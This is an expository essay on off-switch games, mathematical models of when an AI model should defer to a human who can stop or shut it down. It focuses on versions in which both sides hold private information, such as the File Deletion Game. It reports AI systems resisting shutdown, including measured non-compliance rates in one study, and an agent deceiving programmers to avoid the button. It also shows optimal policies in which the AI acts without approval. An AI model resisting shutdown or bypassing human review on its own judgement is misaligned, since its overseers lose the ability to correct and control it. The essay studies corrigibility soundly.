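# Off-switch games in which the human and the AI each have private information

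## The original off-switch game and its assumption about what the human knows

An off-switch game is a small mathematical model of one decision by an AI assistant. The assistant can act immediately, wait for a human to decide whether to allow the action or switch the assistant off, or switch itself off. Researchers use the model to work out when an assistant trying to do well by the human has reason to leave the decision to her. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) introduced the original version, in which the human knows how good the action would be, the assistant does not, and the assistant can never do better than to wait. In later versions, each side has information the other lacks, and always waiting can be worse than another plan.

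### The shutdown problem

Turning a computer program off is usually trivial. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which has no information about being shut down and no means of preventing it. But an agent that knows about its off switch and can interfere with it usually has a reason to do so, because staying on helps it with its task, whatever the task is. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Thornley defines the shutdown problem as designing agents that shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, don't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue their goals competently.

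In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) tried the obvious fix of giving the agent one score for its ordinary work and another for shutting down once someone presses the button. If the shutdown score is too low, the agent gains by preventing people from pressing the button, for example by deceiving its programmers. If it is too high, the agent gains by getting someone to press the button, and it might do harm on purpose to make that happen. Balancing the two scores removes both incentives, but it leaves the agent indifferent to the button, with no positive reason to let people use it.

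Researchers disagree about how much of a problem this is in practice. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that staying on may serve one of an agent's goals and conflict with another, such as respect for human preferences, so we can't tell whether it would resist shutdown without knowing its goals and how much weight each has. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted shutdown requests into recorded work sessions and tested seven current models, giving them a tool to check that a request was genuine. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on one set of coding tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in replayed sessions of real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weights model, reached 11.7% on the second set, and 47.5% in runs without the checking tool. Overall rates are low, at least when the agent can verify who is asking, but they vary widely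 between models and settings.

### Three choices and one payoff

The off-switch game starts from the kind of goal that Thorstad mentions, where the assistant aims only to serve the human but is unsure what would serve her. In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Hadfield-Menell similarly describes the wider family of models, called assistance games, as having two players who share a goal and differ mainly in what information they have.

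Chance sets U, the value to the human of the assistant's proposed action. The human learns U, but the assistant knows only how likely each possible value is. The assistant moves first and has three options. It can bypass her and act, for example by disabling the off switch. It can tell her what it would like to do and wait for her to either allow it or switch the assistant off. Or it can switch itself off. Both players receive U if the action happens and 0 if it does not. Asking does not reduce the payoff in this model, since an approved action yields the same U as one the assistant takes on its own.

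Now suppose that the human chooses well. She lets the action through when U is zero or more and stops it when U is negative, so waiting pays U in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, which is to say max(U, 0). Averaged over the possible values of U, that comes to E[max(U, 0)], where E stands for the average weighted by probability. Without her, the assistant can act and earn E[U] on average, or switch off and earn 0, and the best it can do is the larger of the two. But max(U, 0) is never smaller than U and never smaller than 0, whatever U turns out to be, and so the same holds for the averages:

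E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

That is the whole result. Take an action that is worth +4 or −6 to the human with equal chance:

| Assistant's choice | If U = +4 | If U = −6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | +4 | −6 | −1 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | +4 | 0 | +2 |

The human adds 2 to what the assistant could earn alone. In general, she adds the smaller of the average loss she prevents, compared with always acting (here 3), and the average gain she permits, compared with always switching off (here 2). Both are positive if the action could turn out either good or bad. If the assistant is certain which it is, one of them is zero, and waiting does no better than the assistant's best choice on its own.

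An AI that is confident, but not certain, that the human will approve of an action has less reason to wait for the human's decision, but still has some. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example of Russell's in which an assistant called Rob considers booking an expensive hotel for a woman called Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is then worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range instead runs from −10 to 90, Rob is 90% sure that Alice will like the hotel. Booking at once is then worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so Rob gains only 0.5 by asking.

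Hadfield-Menell and colleagues liken the result to a theorem about the value of information. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under standard assumptions, someone who can get free information before making a choice never expects to do worse by getting it. Alice's answer is this kind of information because it reveals whether U is positive or negative.

### What the human has to know

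All of this depends on the human's answer being related to U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this by replacing the human with a random event, such as lightning. If the action goes through with a fixed probability unrelated to U, waiting is never better than both acting and switching off. With a coin toss in place of the human, waiting in the example above has an expected value of −0.5, so the assistant should switch off. They also consider an autonomous car driving a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. Neth calculates that in the second hotel case, even a chance of about 1.2% that Alice gives the wrong answer makes booking without asking the better choice.

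The basic result excludes such cases by assuming that the human is rational. But even a perfectly rational human can approve the good actions and stop the bad ones only if she knows U. This is a stronger requirement than it may seem, because U depends both on what she wants and on what the action will bring about. Alice probably knows her own taste in hotels better than Rob does. But if Rob has read a notice about building work next door and Alice has not, she may reasonably approve a booking that she would have refused had she seen the notice.

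Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note in a footnote that the human and the machine may have different information about the world. They are concerned about an assistant that lacks some key fact and so chooses a course that the human knows to be disastrous. That is a good reason to have an off switch, but it covers only the case in which the human knows more. Their model leaves out the opposite case, in which the assistant knows the key fact and the human does not. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) state this precisely in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, writing that in the original game the assistant sees nothing that the human does not also know.

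The argument assumes only that the human knows everything the assistant knows that bears on U, not that she is omniscient. If neither she nor the assistant knows whether it will rain tomorrow, her judgement is still the better informed of the two, and the assistant loses nothing by waiting for it.

Without that assumption, the result can reverse. Suppose the payoffs and the shared goal stay the same, but now the assistant sees whether the action is worth +4 or −6 and the human doesn't. If the assistant always waits, the human knows only that the action is worth −1 on average, so she always switches the assistant off and both earn 0. If the assistant instead acts when it sees +4 and switches itself off when it sees −6, both earn 2 on average.

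Neth observes that when the assistant waits, it gathers information and also hands the decision to the human, since it cannot go ahead after a refusal. In the original game this does no harm, because the human chooses exactly what the assistant would choose if it knew U. But if the assistant has information of its own, that information may go unused when it hands over the decision.

### Why the assumption is doubtful

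The people who worry most about shutdown are thinking of very capable systems, which are the least likely to know less than their overseers. Garber and colleagues mention that an AI might observe more of its surroundings than a human does because it has faster computation and access to more sensors. For example, an assistant that has just gone through a few thousand files has seen things that the person who asked for the work has not, and she could not catch up in the time it takes to answer a question.

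Papers on present-day AI agents, meaning systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, describe the same gap. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls the amount of content relevant to an overseer "massive" and describes users who approve one request after another until they stop paying close attention. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the activity compounds with the number of agents, and that reviewers who come to over-trust the output stop maintaining their own understanding of the task. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) attributes the difficulty partly to speed and partly to people's limited understanding of how agents reach their decisions.

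Few figures are available, but according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Claude Code users approve 97% of its requests for permission. Most of those requests are probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic notes, so we would expect a high approval rate from attentive users as well as from users who no longer read the requests. The approval rate alone therefore doesn't show whether users are attentive, as the off-switch game requires.

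Hadfield-Menell gives a clearer example in the interview with Filan. A self-driving car should not always wait for its passenger, because a distracted passenger needs time to refocus and work out how to drive, and until then the car's best guess is better than anything she would do. Her preferences are sound and she knows she wants to arrive safely, but she lacks the car's view of the road.

The human also knows things the AI does not. The passenger knows where she is going and why, and Alice knows things about her trip that she never told Rob. In most real cases, each side knows something the other doesn't, and to describe these cases we have to separate the situation from what each player sees of it.

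The state is everything about the situation that affects the payoff. A player's observation is what that player sees of the state before choosing, which may be all of it, part of it, or nothing useful. Private information is whatever one player's observation reveals and the other's does not. A policy is a plan, fixed in advance, for what a player will do after each possible observation. A common payoff is a single score that both players try to maximise. Players with a common payoff agree about which outcomes are good, but they may disagree about which action will produce one, because they may have seen different things.

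In the original game, the state is U, and the human observes it fully. She allows the action when U is at least zero and switches the assistant off otherwise. The assistant observes nothing that distinguishes one state from another, so it makes the same choice in every state. If it had observations of its own, it could wait after some and act after others.

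## How the game works when each side sees only part of the situation

Garber and colleagues built a version of the off-switch game, called the partially observable off-switch game (PO-OSG), in which the assistant has its own observations and the human may be missing some of the facts. The players have the same choices as in the original game, and only their information is different.

### The definition

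To set up a PO-OSG, we list the possible states and give each one a probability. These probabilities are called the prior. We then need an observation structure, which is a rule giving, for every state, the probability of each pair of observations that the human and the assistant might receive. Finally, each state S has two payoffs: u_a(S) if the action goes ahead and u_o(S) if it does not. The game then runs as follows:

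1. Chance draws a state from the prior and gives each player an observation. Neither player sees the other's.
2. The assistant acts, waits or switches itself off.
3. If the assistant waited, the human says ON, which lets the action go ahead, or OFF, which stops it.
4. Both players receive u_a(S) if the action went ahead and u_o(S) if it did not.

The observation structure is defined over pairs of observations, one for the human and one for the AI, because the two may be related. For example, if Rob and Alice have both read the same hotel review, each can infer something about what the other knows. The state also includes the human's preferences, such as Alice's taste in hotels, which she observes but the assistant may not.

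In the original game u_o is always 0, but here it can vary from state to state, since doing nothing is sometimes harmful. The players' choices depend only on the difference u_a − u_o, because all they control is whether the action happens.

An optimal policy pair is a plan for each player such that no other pair of plans has a higher expected payoff. Garber and colleagues show that the players lose nothing by leaving randomness out of their plans. If the assistant tosses a coin to decide whether to act or wait, its expected payoff is the average of the expected payoffs from acting and waiting, so choosing the better option is at least as good. The same is true for the human. With finitely many observations, there are finitely many plans without randomness, so at least one pair of them must be optimal.

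### What the model assumes

The players have a common payoff, so the assistant aims at what is good for the human. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, studies a related model in which this can fail because a programming error gives the AI a reward function with the wrong sign in 10% of cases. The AI doesn't know about the error, and a faulty AI may ignore an instruction to shut down because it is sure that continuing is better. In one of Carey's games, the resulting losses are so large that no strategy for the human has a positive expected payoff.

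The structure of the game is also common knowledge. Both players know the prior, the observation structure and the payoffs, both know that the other knows them, and so on. The human can't see what the assistant saw, but she knows everything it might have seen and how likely each possibility was, which is a strong assumption to make about someone who has just installed an AI system.

The game assumes that asking for human feedback carries no penalty, that there is only one round, and that the human is rational. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) shows that if any one of these assumptions fails, an assistant with the right goal may stop deferring to the human (CIRL is an older name for assistance games). *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) studies a model in which both sides have private information, asking carries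 a penalty, and the players can interact repeatedly.

Rational behavior is harder to define for the human here because she no longer knows what the action is worth. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives a formal condition called vigilance, under which the human says OFF whenever u_a has a lower expected value than u_o, given her own observation, the assistant's move and any message it has sent. She considers the assistant's move because she can learn something about what the assistant saw from its decision to wait.

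The model also takes obedience for granted, so the only way for the assistant to avoid a refusal is not to ask.

Nayebi calls the PO-OSG the most general variant of the off-switch game, which is fair as far as information goes. But *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) lists it alongside variants with other additions, such as further rounds or a cost of communication, and introduces one with several assistants. The PO-OSG has none of these features. Most of its assumptions make deference easier, so if the assistant still has reason not to wait, we can't attribute that to bad goals, a careless human or the time she takes to answer.

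### When waiting is the best choice

Suppose the human has settled on a plan and the assistant knows it. The assistant has just received an observation, o, and must decide whether to wait.

Compare waiting with acting. If the human would say ON, the action happens either way and the two choices earn the same. They differ only if she would say OFF, when acting earns u_a and waiting earns u_o. So waiting is at least as good as acting if

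E[(u_a − u_o) · 1{OFF} | o] ≤ 0

Here 1{OFF} equals 1 when she says OFF and 0 otherwise, and the vertical bar means "given that the assistant has observed o". Across the cases in which she would stop the action, it must be harmful or neutral on balance.

Now compare waiting with switching off. These earn the same if she would say OFF, since nothing happens either way, and they differ only if she would say ON. Waiting is at least as good as switching off if

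E[(u_a − u_o) · 1{ON} | o] ≥ 0

If both conditions hold, the assistant can't do better than wait. If either fails, it should act when the average of u_a − u_o, given o, is positive and switch off when that average is negative. Garber and colleagues use the same two comparisons, arranged slightly differently, to compute the assistant's best reply to a given human plan.

In the original game with a rational human, both conditions hold automatically because the first average is the negative of the loss she prevents and the second is the gain she permits.

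A human with partial information gives no such guarantee. Her refusal of an action may be right on average across everything the assistant might have seen, but the assistant knows what it actually saw and may be able to predict that refusing is a mistake in this case.

### The File Deletion Game

Garber and colleagues illustrate this with a small example. A human wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, with equal chance, and only she knows which. The assistant has code for the job, which is either legacy code that works only on version 1.0 or modern code that works only on version 2.0. The two types are equally likely whichever version she has, and only the assistant knows which it has.

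Compatible code has a payoff of 3 on version 1.0 and 5 on version 2.0, which runs faster. Modern code crashes a computer running version 1.0, for a payoff of −5. Legacy code on version 2.0 fails to delete the files but does little harm, for a payoff of −1. If nobody runs the code, the payoff is 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

The human sees the row and the assistant sees the column. Each of the four cells has a probability of 1/4.

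Suppose first that the assistant always waits. The human then learns nothing about the code from its request. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she says OFF. On version 2.0, it is worth +2 on average, so she says ON. The code runs only in the bottom row, and the expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

Under that plan, when the assistant sees modern code, the cases the human would stop contribute ½ × (−5) = −2.5 and the cases she would allow contribute ½ × 5 = +2.5. Both conditions hold, so the assistant should wait. When it sees legacy code, the cases she would stop contribute ½ × 3 = +1.5 and the cases she would allow contribute ½ × (−1) = −0.5. Both conditions fail because she would refuse the code on the version where it works and approve it on the version where it doesn't. Given legacy code, waiting earns −0.5 on average, switching off earns 0 and acting earns 1.

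So the assistant should run legacy code at once and consult the human only about modern code. She has no reason to change her plan, since she should still stop modern code on version 1.0 and allow it on version 2.0. The code now runs in every cell except the one worth −5, and the expected payoff rises from 1 to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The whole gain comes from running legacy code on version 1.0, which works but which she would have stopped.

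We can check that no other pair does better by finding the assistant's best reply to each of the human's four possible plans.

| Human says ON | Assistant's best reply to legacy code | Assistant's best reply to modern code | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Act | Any choice | 1/2 |
| Only on version 1.0 | Wait | Act or switch off | 3/4 |
| Only on version 2.0 | Act | Wait | 7/4 |
| Always | Act or wait | Any choice | 1/2 |

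The best pair is therefore unique, and it does better than leaving everything to one player. An assistant with no human to consult could earn only 1/2, and a human who makes every decision earns 1.

### Agreeing on a plan

In the pair worth 3/4 in the table, the human allows the code only on version 1.0, and the assistant waits on legacy code and switches off on modern code. Each plan is a best reply to the other, so neither player can do better by changing only their own. The human, for example, is consulted only about legacy code, and is right to allow it on version 1.0 and stop it on version 2.0. Yet this pair earns less than half of what the optimal pair earns. To reach the optimal pair, both players have to change their plans.

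In the File Deletion Game, common knowledge solves this problem in principle, because both players can work out the single best pair. Garber and colleagues also describe a game with two best pairs. Each player sees a number that is equally likely to be 1 or 2, and the action is worth 2 if the numbers differ and −1 if they match. In one pair, the assistant acts on a 1 and waits on a 2, while the human says ON if she sees a 1. The other pair swaps the roles of 1 and 2, and each pair earns 3/4 on average. But if the assistant follows the first pair and the human follows the second, they earn 0 on average. Players in such a game need a convention or prior agreement as well as a shared goal.

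Finding the best pair can also be hard. Checking each of the human's plans is easy when there are four, but each additional possible observation doubles the number, so 20 possible observations give more than a million plans. Garber and colleagues prove that deciding whether some pair of plans reaches a given payoff is NP-complete, so a fast method for solving every such game would also give fast methods for a very large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. But the assistant's best reply to a single known human plan is quick to compute.

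Optimal pairs are therefore safer to treat as a benchmark than as a prediction. They describe how two players with a shared goal would act if they could plan together and reason without limits. Garber and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not capture the behavior of algorithms that fail to find these solutions.

### Why the players cannot earn 2

Even the best pair runs legacy code on version 2.0, where it is useless. Someone who knew both the version and the type of code would run the code only when they matched, and would earn an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. The two players know both facts between them, but they can't do the same.

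The human and the assistant can't always make the right choice, because the human doesn't know the type of code and the assistant doesn't know the version. Legacy code should run on version 1.0 but not on version 2.0. If the assistant always runs legacy code, it will be wrong on version 2.0, and if it always switches off, it will be wrong on version 1.0. To be right on both, it has to wait for the human to decide. The same reasoning applies to modern code. But on version 1.0, the human would then have to say ON to legacy code and OFF to modern code, and she can't tell which it is because the assistant waits in both cases.

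The same argument gives a general rule for games like this one, in which the two observations together identify the state. The action happens in every row of a column where the assistant acts, and in no row of a column where it switches off. In a column where it waits, the action happens in exactly the rows where the human says ON, and these rows are the same for every waiting column. No pair of plans can produce any other pattern. An optimal pair takes the action in the best subset of states that a pair of plans can produce, or, in Garber and colleagues' term, the best "accessible" subset.

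A table with two rows and two columns has 16 possible sets of cells, and the players can reach 14 of them, all but the two diagonals. In the File Deletion Game, the ideal set is a diagonal. The reachable proportion falls quickly as the table grows, to only 926 of 65,536 sets with four rows and four columns. The players don't necessarily lose much, since most of the other sets would be bad choices anyway and a reachable set may come close to the ideal, as 7/4 does to 2. But the human can give only one answer for each of her observations, whatever the assistant might be asking about.

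### What the example proves

Like Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, the File Deletion Game assumes a rational human who shares the assistant's goal. But in its only optimal pair of policies, the assistant runs legacy code without asking her. So always deferring to the human can be suboptimal even when she is rational, shares the assistant's goal and has private information to contribute.

One example is enough to refute a general claim, but it doesn't show how often real situations look like this. It also doesn't settle whether acting without asking is bad, since here it raises both players' payoffs.

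Sometimes an assistant that doesn't wait for the human is switching itself off rather than acting without her approval. Suppose legacy code on version 2.0 did more damage, with a payoff of −4 instead of −1. The assistant's best plan would then be to switch itself off when it sees legacy code and wait when it sees modern code. This plan would earn 5/4, compared with 1/4 for always waiting. The human would still have no say over legacy code, but now because the assistant would drop it before she could approve it by mistake.

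## Who should decide when one side knows all that the other knows

In the File Deletion Game, each player can prevent a mistake that the other would make. The problem is simpler if one player knows nothing that the other doesn't. Garber and colleagues prove that this player can then leave the decision to the other, even if neither knows the whole state.

### Redundant observations

A player's observations are redundant if they tell us nothing about the state beyond what the other player's observation already does. Write S for the state, O_H for what the human observes and O_A for what the assistant observes. The assistant's observations are redundant if

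P(S | O_H, O_A) = P(S | O_H)

so that someone who knew what the human saw would learn nothing more about the state from what the assistant saw. Swapping O_H and O_A gives the definition for the human.

In the simplest case, the assistant sees only part of what the human sees. Its information is also redundant if it sees a noisy copy of her observation. Suppose Rob is considering booking a boat trip for Alice, worth +10 if the day is dry and −20 if it rains, which are equally likely. Alice has read a forecast that is right 80% of the time, whatever the weather. Rob has received the same forecast over a faulty connection that reverses it one time in six. Alice doesn't know whether Rob's copy was reversed, but this doesn't matter because the reversals have nothing to do with the weather.

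If Rob always waits, Alice approves the trip after a dry forecast, when it is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, and refuses after a forecast of rain, when it is worth −14. Each forecast comes up half the time, so they earn 2 on average. Rob can't improve on this by using the copy. If it shows rain, Alice may still have read a dry forecast, in which case the trip is worth 4 and Rob should let her approve it. If it shows dry weather, booking at once earns 1 on average, while asking earns about 3.3.

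Rob's copy matches the weather 70% of the time. If he instead has a forecast from another weather service that is also right 70% of the time but makes its mistakes independently of Alice's, it gives him information she lacks. When his forecast predicts rain and hers predicts dry weather, the chance of a dry day falls from 80% to about 63%, and the trip is worth about −1. Alice can't see Rob's forecast, so if Rob always waits, she approves such trips. Dropping the trip whenever his forecast predicts rain raises the average payoff from 2 to 2.2. An assistant can therefore add useful information even when it is less accurate than the human.

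### Why the better-informed player can decide alone

Garber and colleagues show in Proposition 4.3 that if the assistant's observations are redundant, there is an optimal policy pair in which the assistant always waits, and if the human's observations are redundant, there is one in which the assistant never waits.

The proof is easiest when the human can work out exactly what the assistant saw. For any optimal pair of strategies, she can then work out what the assistant would do and whether the action would go ahead. The assistant can therefore always wait, and she can say ON in exactly the cases where the action would have gone ahead. The result is the same in every state, so the new pair is also optimal. If instead the assistant can work out what the human saw, it can get the same results as any optimal pair by acting or switching itself off.

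With a noisy copy, the human can't reconstruct the assistant's observation. But once we know what she saw, whatever variation remains in the assistant's observation is unrelated to the state. A plan that depends on it is no better than one that depends on a coin toss, and coin tosses don't help. To put a number on this, let h be an observation the human might receive, and let v(h) be the average of u_a − u_o given h, which is how much the action is worth to someone who has seen h. The most that any pair of plans can gain over never taking the action is

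E[max(v(O_H), 0)]

The players gain exactly this much if the assistant always waits and the human says ON whenever v(h) is positive.

The original off-switch game is the special case in which the human observes U, so v equals U and the formula becomes E[max(U, 0)], as before. The proposition also covers a human who has only an estimate of U. Alice doesn't know whether it will rain, so she will sometimes approve a trip that turns out badly. Rob should still wait for her, because he has seen nothing that could correct her mistakes.

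Proposition 4.3 guarantees that an optimal pair of the stated kind exists, but other pairs may also be optimal. If Rob and Alice have both read the same forecast, each player's observations are redundant and both halves of the proposition apply. Rob can either ask every time or book after a dry forecast and drop the trip after a rainy one. Both plans earn 2, so an assistant that cares only about the common payoff has no reason to prefer asking.

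Hadfield-Menell and colleagues get a stronger result for the original game, where waiting is strictly best if U could be either positive or negative. Similarly, the assistant here waits in every optimal pair if its observations are redundant and, for all it knows, the human may have seen something that makes the action worth taking or something that makes it harmful. Both conditions hold when Rob has the faulty connection, whichever forecast arrives, but not when he has the same forecast as Alice.

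Garber and colleagues also prove a version of this result for individual observations. Suppose the assistant in the File Deletion Game sometimes finds the version number in a log file. When it does, it knows everything the human knows and doesn't need to ask her, though it may still need to ask on computers where it doesn't find the number. Similarly, if the assistant can tell from its observation that the human knows it too, it can leave that decision to her.

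Both halves of the proposition rest on strong assumptions. The state includes the human's preferences, so her observations are redundant only if the assistant knows everything relevant that she knows about what she wants. Better sensors and faster computation don't give it that knowledge. The assistant's observations are redundant only if the human knows everything useful in the files it has just read, perhaps because it was able to tell her all of it. Most real cases probably lie between these extremes, and to analyze them we need a way to compare observation structures.

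### Comparing observation structures

In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell showed when one source of information is at least as good as another for every possible decision a single decision-maker could face. This is true exactly when adding noise to the first source, known as garbling, can produce the second (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2022, *Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams*).

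With two players, a garbling takes the pair of observations (h, o), where h is the human's and o is the assistant's, and replaces it with a new pair (h′, o′) according to some probabilities ν(h′, o′ | h, o). In an independent garbling, each player's observation gets its own noise, with no reference to what the other player saw:

ν(h′, o′ | h, o) = ν_H(h′ | h) × ν_A(o′ | o)

A coordinated garbling is a random mixture of independent ones:

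ν = q₁ν₁ + q₂ν₂ + … + qₙνₙ

Here each νᵢ is an independent garbling, and the weights qᵢ are probabilities that add up to 1. This is equivalent to picking one νᵢ at random, regardless of the state or the observations, and applying it to both players' observations. For example, a power cut might blank both players' screens half the time. The screens always fail together, which couldn't happen with independent noise, but neither player's screen reveals anything about what was on the other.

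Garber and colleagues call one observation structure more informative than another if a coordinated garbling turns the first into the second. If P₁ and P₂ give the probabilities of each pair of observations under the two structures, this means that for every state s,

P₂(h′, o′ | s) = Σ ν(h′, o′ | h, o) × P₁(h, o | s)

where the sum runs over all pairs (h, o). For example, a structure that shows the human her full version number is more informative than one that shows her only the first digit, if the assistant sees the same thing in both. Many structures can't be ranked in this way. If we showed the human the type of code instead of the version number, she would gain one fact and lose another, and no amount of noise turns either fact into the other.

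### Why more information never lowers the best payoff

Theorem 4.7 in Garber and colleagues' paper connects this definition to the payoff. The theorem comes from *Signaling and mediation in games with common interests* (Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya, 2010), which compares information structures by the highest payoff that players with a common interest can reach. The most important part for off-switch games is that a more informative structure never has a lower optimal payoff, whatever the prior and the payoffs.

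The proof is that players with the more informative observations can add the noise themselves and then follow the plans that would be optimal with the noisier ones. If the garbling is coordinated, a shared random draw determines which noise each player adds. The expected payoff is an average over the possible draws, so at least one draw does at least as well as the average. The players can agree on that draw in advance and then each add noise privately. They can therefore always match the optimal payoff of the less informative structure, and they may be able to beat it.

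This argument requires the players to have a common payoff. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel give an example with two teams that have different goals, each trying to guess a hidden number between 0 and 1. A team gets a penalty of 2 if the other team guesses exactly right. Otherwise, its penalty depends on how far its guess is from the number and from the other team's guess. When nobody knows anything about the number, both teams guess ½ and each gets an average penalty of 1/6. When everybody knows the number, both guess it exactly and each gets a penalty of 2. Both teams would be better off ignoring what they know, but neither can rely on the other to do so. Players with a common payoff have no such conflict, because they can plan to ignore information and both would want to if it helped.

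Even so, the theorem compares only the best pairs of plans. If two players in the File Deletion Game have settled on the pair worth 3/4, when 7/4 is possible, better information is not guaranteed to help them.

Garber and colleagues apply the theorem only to games with finitely many states and observations, because Lehrer and colleagues proved their result for that case. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel extend it to any number of players and, under some technical conditions, to infinite sets of states and observations.

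### Whether the converse holds

Garber and colleagues also state the converse, that if one structure is at least as good as another in every off-switch game, it must be more informative. This doesn't follow from the 2010 theorem, which covers all common-interest games. The theorem implies that a structure that is not more informative than another does worse in some common-interest game, but that game may not be an off-switch game. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel's own proof of the converse uses games in which each player has as many possible actions as observations, but the human in an off-switch game has only two actions, ON and OFF.

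In fact, the converse is false for off-switch games. Suppose a computer runs one of three versions, X, Y or Z, and the assistant observes nothing. Compare two ways of informing the human:

- **Unreliable display:** half the time it shows the version, and otherwise it is blank.
- **Exclusion message:** it truthfully names one version that the computer is not running, chosen at random from the two.

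The display is at least as good as the message in every off-switch game. Suppose the human has the message and says ON only after "not X". The action then goes ahead half the time on Y, half the time on Z and never on X. She can get the same result with the display by saying ON only when it shows Y or Z. If she says ON after "not X" or "not Y", the action goes ahead half the time on X, half the time on Y and always on Z. She can match this by saying ON when the display shows Z or is blank. The other cases either are the same with the letters changed or have her always give the same answer, which she can also do with the display.

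Yet no garbling turns the display into the message. When the display is blank, the garbling would have to name a version, and sometimes it would name the one the computer is running. So the display is never worse than the message in an off-switch game, even though it isn't more informative. The message is better in a different game, where the human has to name a version the computer is not running. She always succeeds with the message but fails one time in six with the display.

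This error doesn't affect Garber and colleagues' results about when the assistant waits, which don't rely on the converse.

### Noise that carries information

The theorem fails without the restriction to coordinated garblings. Garber and colleagues show this with their game of two numbers, where the action is worth +2 if the players' numbers differ and −1 if they match. The best pairs of plans in this game earn 3/4.

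Now suppose a machine reads both numbers, reports to the human only whether they differ, and sends the assistant nothing. The assistant always waits, and the human says ON if the numbers differ. The numbers differ half the time, so the expected payoff is ½ × 2 = 1.

The machine's rule is a garbling in the broad sense, since it turns one pair of observations into another. It also destroys information, because someone who hears that the numbers match can't tell whether both are 1 or both are 2. But the optimal payoff rises from 3/4 to 1, because what the human hears now depends on the assistant's number as well as her own.

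A coordinated garbling can't give the human any information about whether the numbers match. Her new observation can depend only on her own number and on a random draw unrelated to the state. Whichever number she sees, the chance of a match is still one half.

The same method works in the File Deletion Game. Suppose the human sees only whether the code is compatible with her computer, and the assistant sees nothing. Neither then knows the version or the type of code. But if the assistant always waits and she approves only compatible code, they get the ideal payoff of 2 instead of 7/4.

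## Why a better-informed human can be consulted less

An assistant can always wait for the human if she knows everything useful that it knows, and it never has to wait if it knows everything useful that she knows. Between these extremes, the assistant does not always wait more as the human's knowledge grows relative to its own. Giving an overseer better tools, or limiting what an AI can look up, may therefore not make the AI ask for approval more often.

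*Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), the first version of their paper on the PO-OSG, draws this guess as a line that rises steadily from "AI knows more" to "Human knows more". It shows that the guess is correct at both ends but can be wrong in between. Giving the human more information makes the assistant wait less in some games (Proposition 4.9), and giving the assistant less information does so in others (Proposition 4.11).

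### What counts as waiting less

Garber and colleagues compare two plans for the assistant by the observations after which it waits. It waits strictly less often under the new plan than under the old one if it stops waiting after at least one observation and doesn't start waiting after any other.

This definition is demanding because it ignores how likely each observation is. Suppose an assistant used to wait only when it saw a common type of file and now waits only when it sees a rare type. It waits much less often than before, but this doesn't count as waiting strictly less often because neither list of observations contains the other. The definition covers only cases in which the assistant would wait less whatever the probabilities of the observations.

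Ties could also be a problem, since an assistant that earns the same by acting and by waiting might do either. Both examples below avoid this because each has exactly one optimal policy pair before the change in information and exactly one after it.

### A human who learns her full version number

The proof of Proposition 4.9 uses a variant of the File Deletion Game. In this variant, the human's computer is equally likely to run version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. The assistant's code is equally likely to be type A, compatible with versions 1.0 and 2.0, or type B, compatible with versions 1.1 and 2.0. As before, only the assistant sees the type of code, and the payoff is 0 if nobody runs it.

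| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose first that the human sees only the first digit of her version number. If it is a 2, both types of code work and she should say ON. If it is a 1, she can't tell version 1.0 from version 1.1, and running the code is harmful on average. The average is −3/4 if the assistant asks about both types, −1/2 if it asks only about code A, and −1 if it asks only about code B. So she should say OFF whenever she sees a 1, whatever the assistant's plan.

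The assistant's best reply is to wait on both types of code. The cases she would stop are worth +1 and −2 with code A, and −5 and +3 with code B, so stopping them prevents harm on balance with either type. The case she would allow is worth +3 with either type. The code therefore runs only on version 2.0, and the expected payoff is (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

The human now sees the full version number, which makes her strictly better informed. She should still say ON when the version is 2.0, which leaves four plans to check.

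| Human on 1.0 | Human on 1.1 | Assistant's best reply to code A | Assistant's best reply to code B | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ON | ON | Act or wait | Act or wait | 1/2 |
| ON | OFF | Wait | Act | 5/6 |
| OFF | ON | Act | Wait | 4/3 |
| OFF | OFF | Wait | Wait | 1 |

In the best pair, which earns 4/3, the assistant runs code A at once and asks only about code B. It asked about both before the human gained this useful information, so it now consults her half as often.

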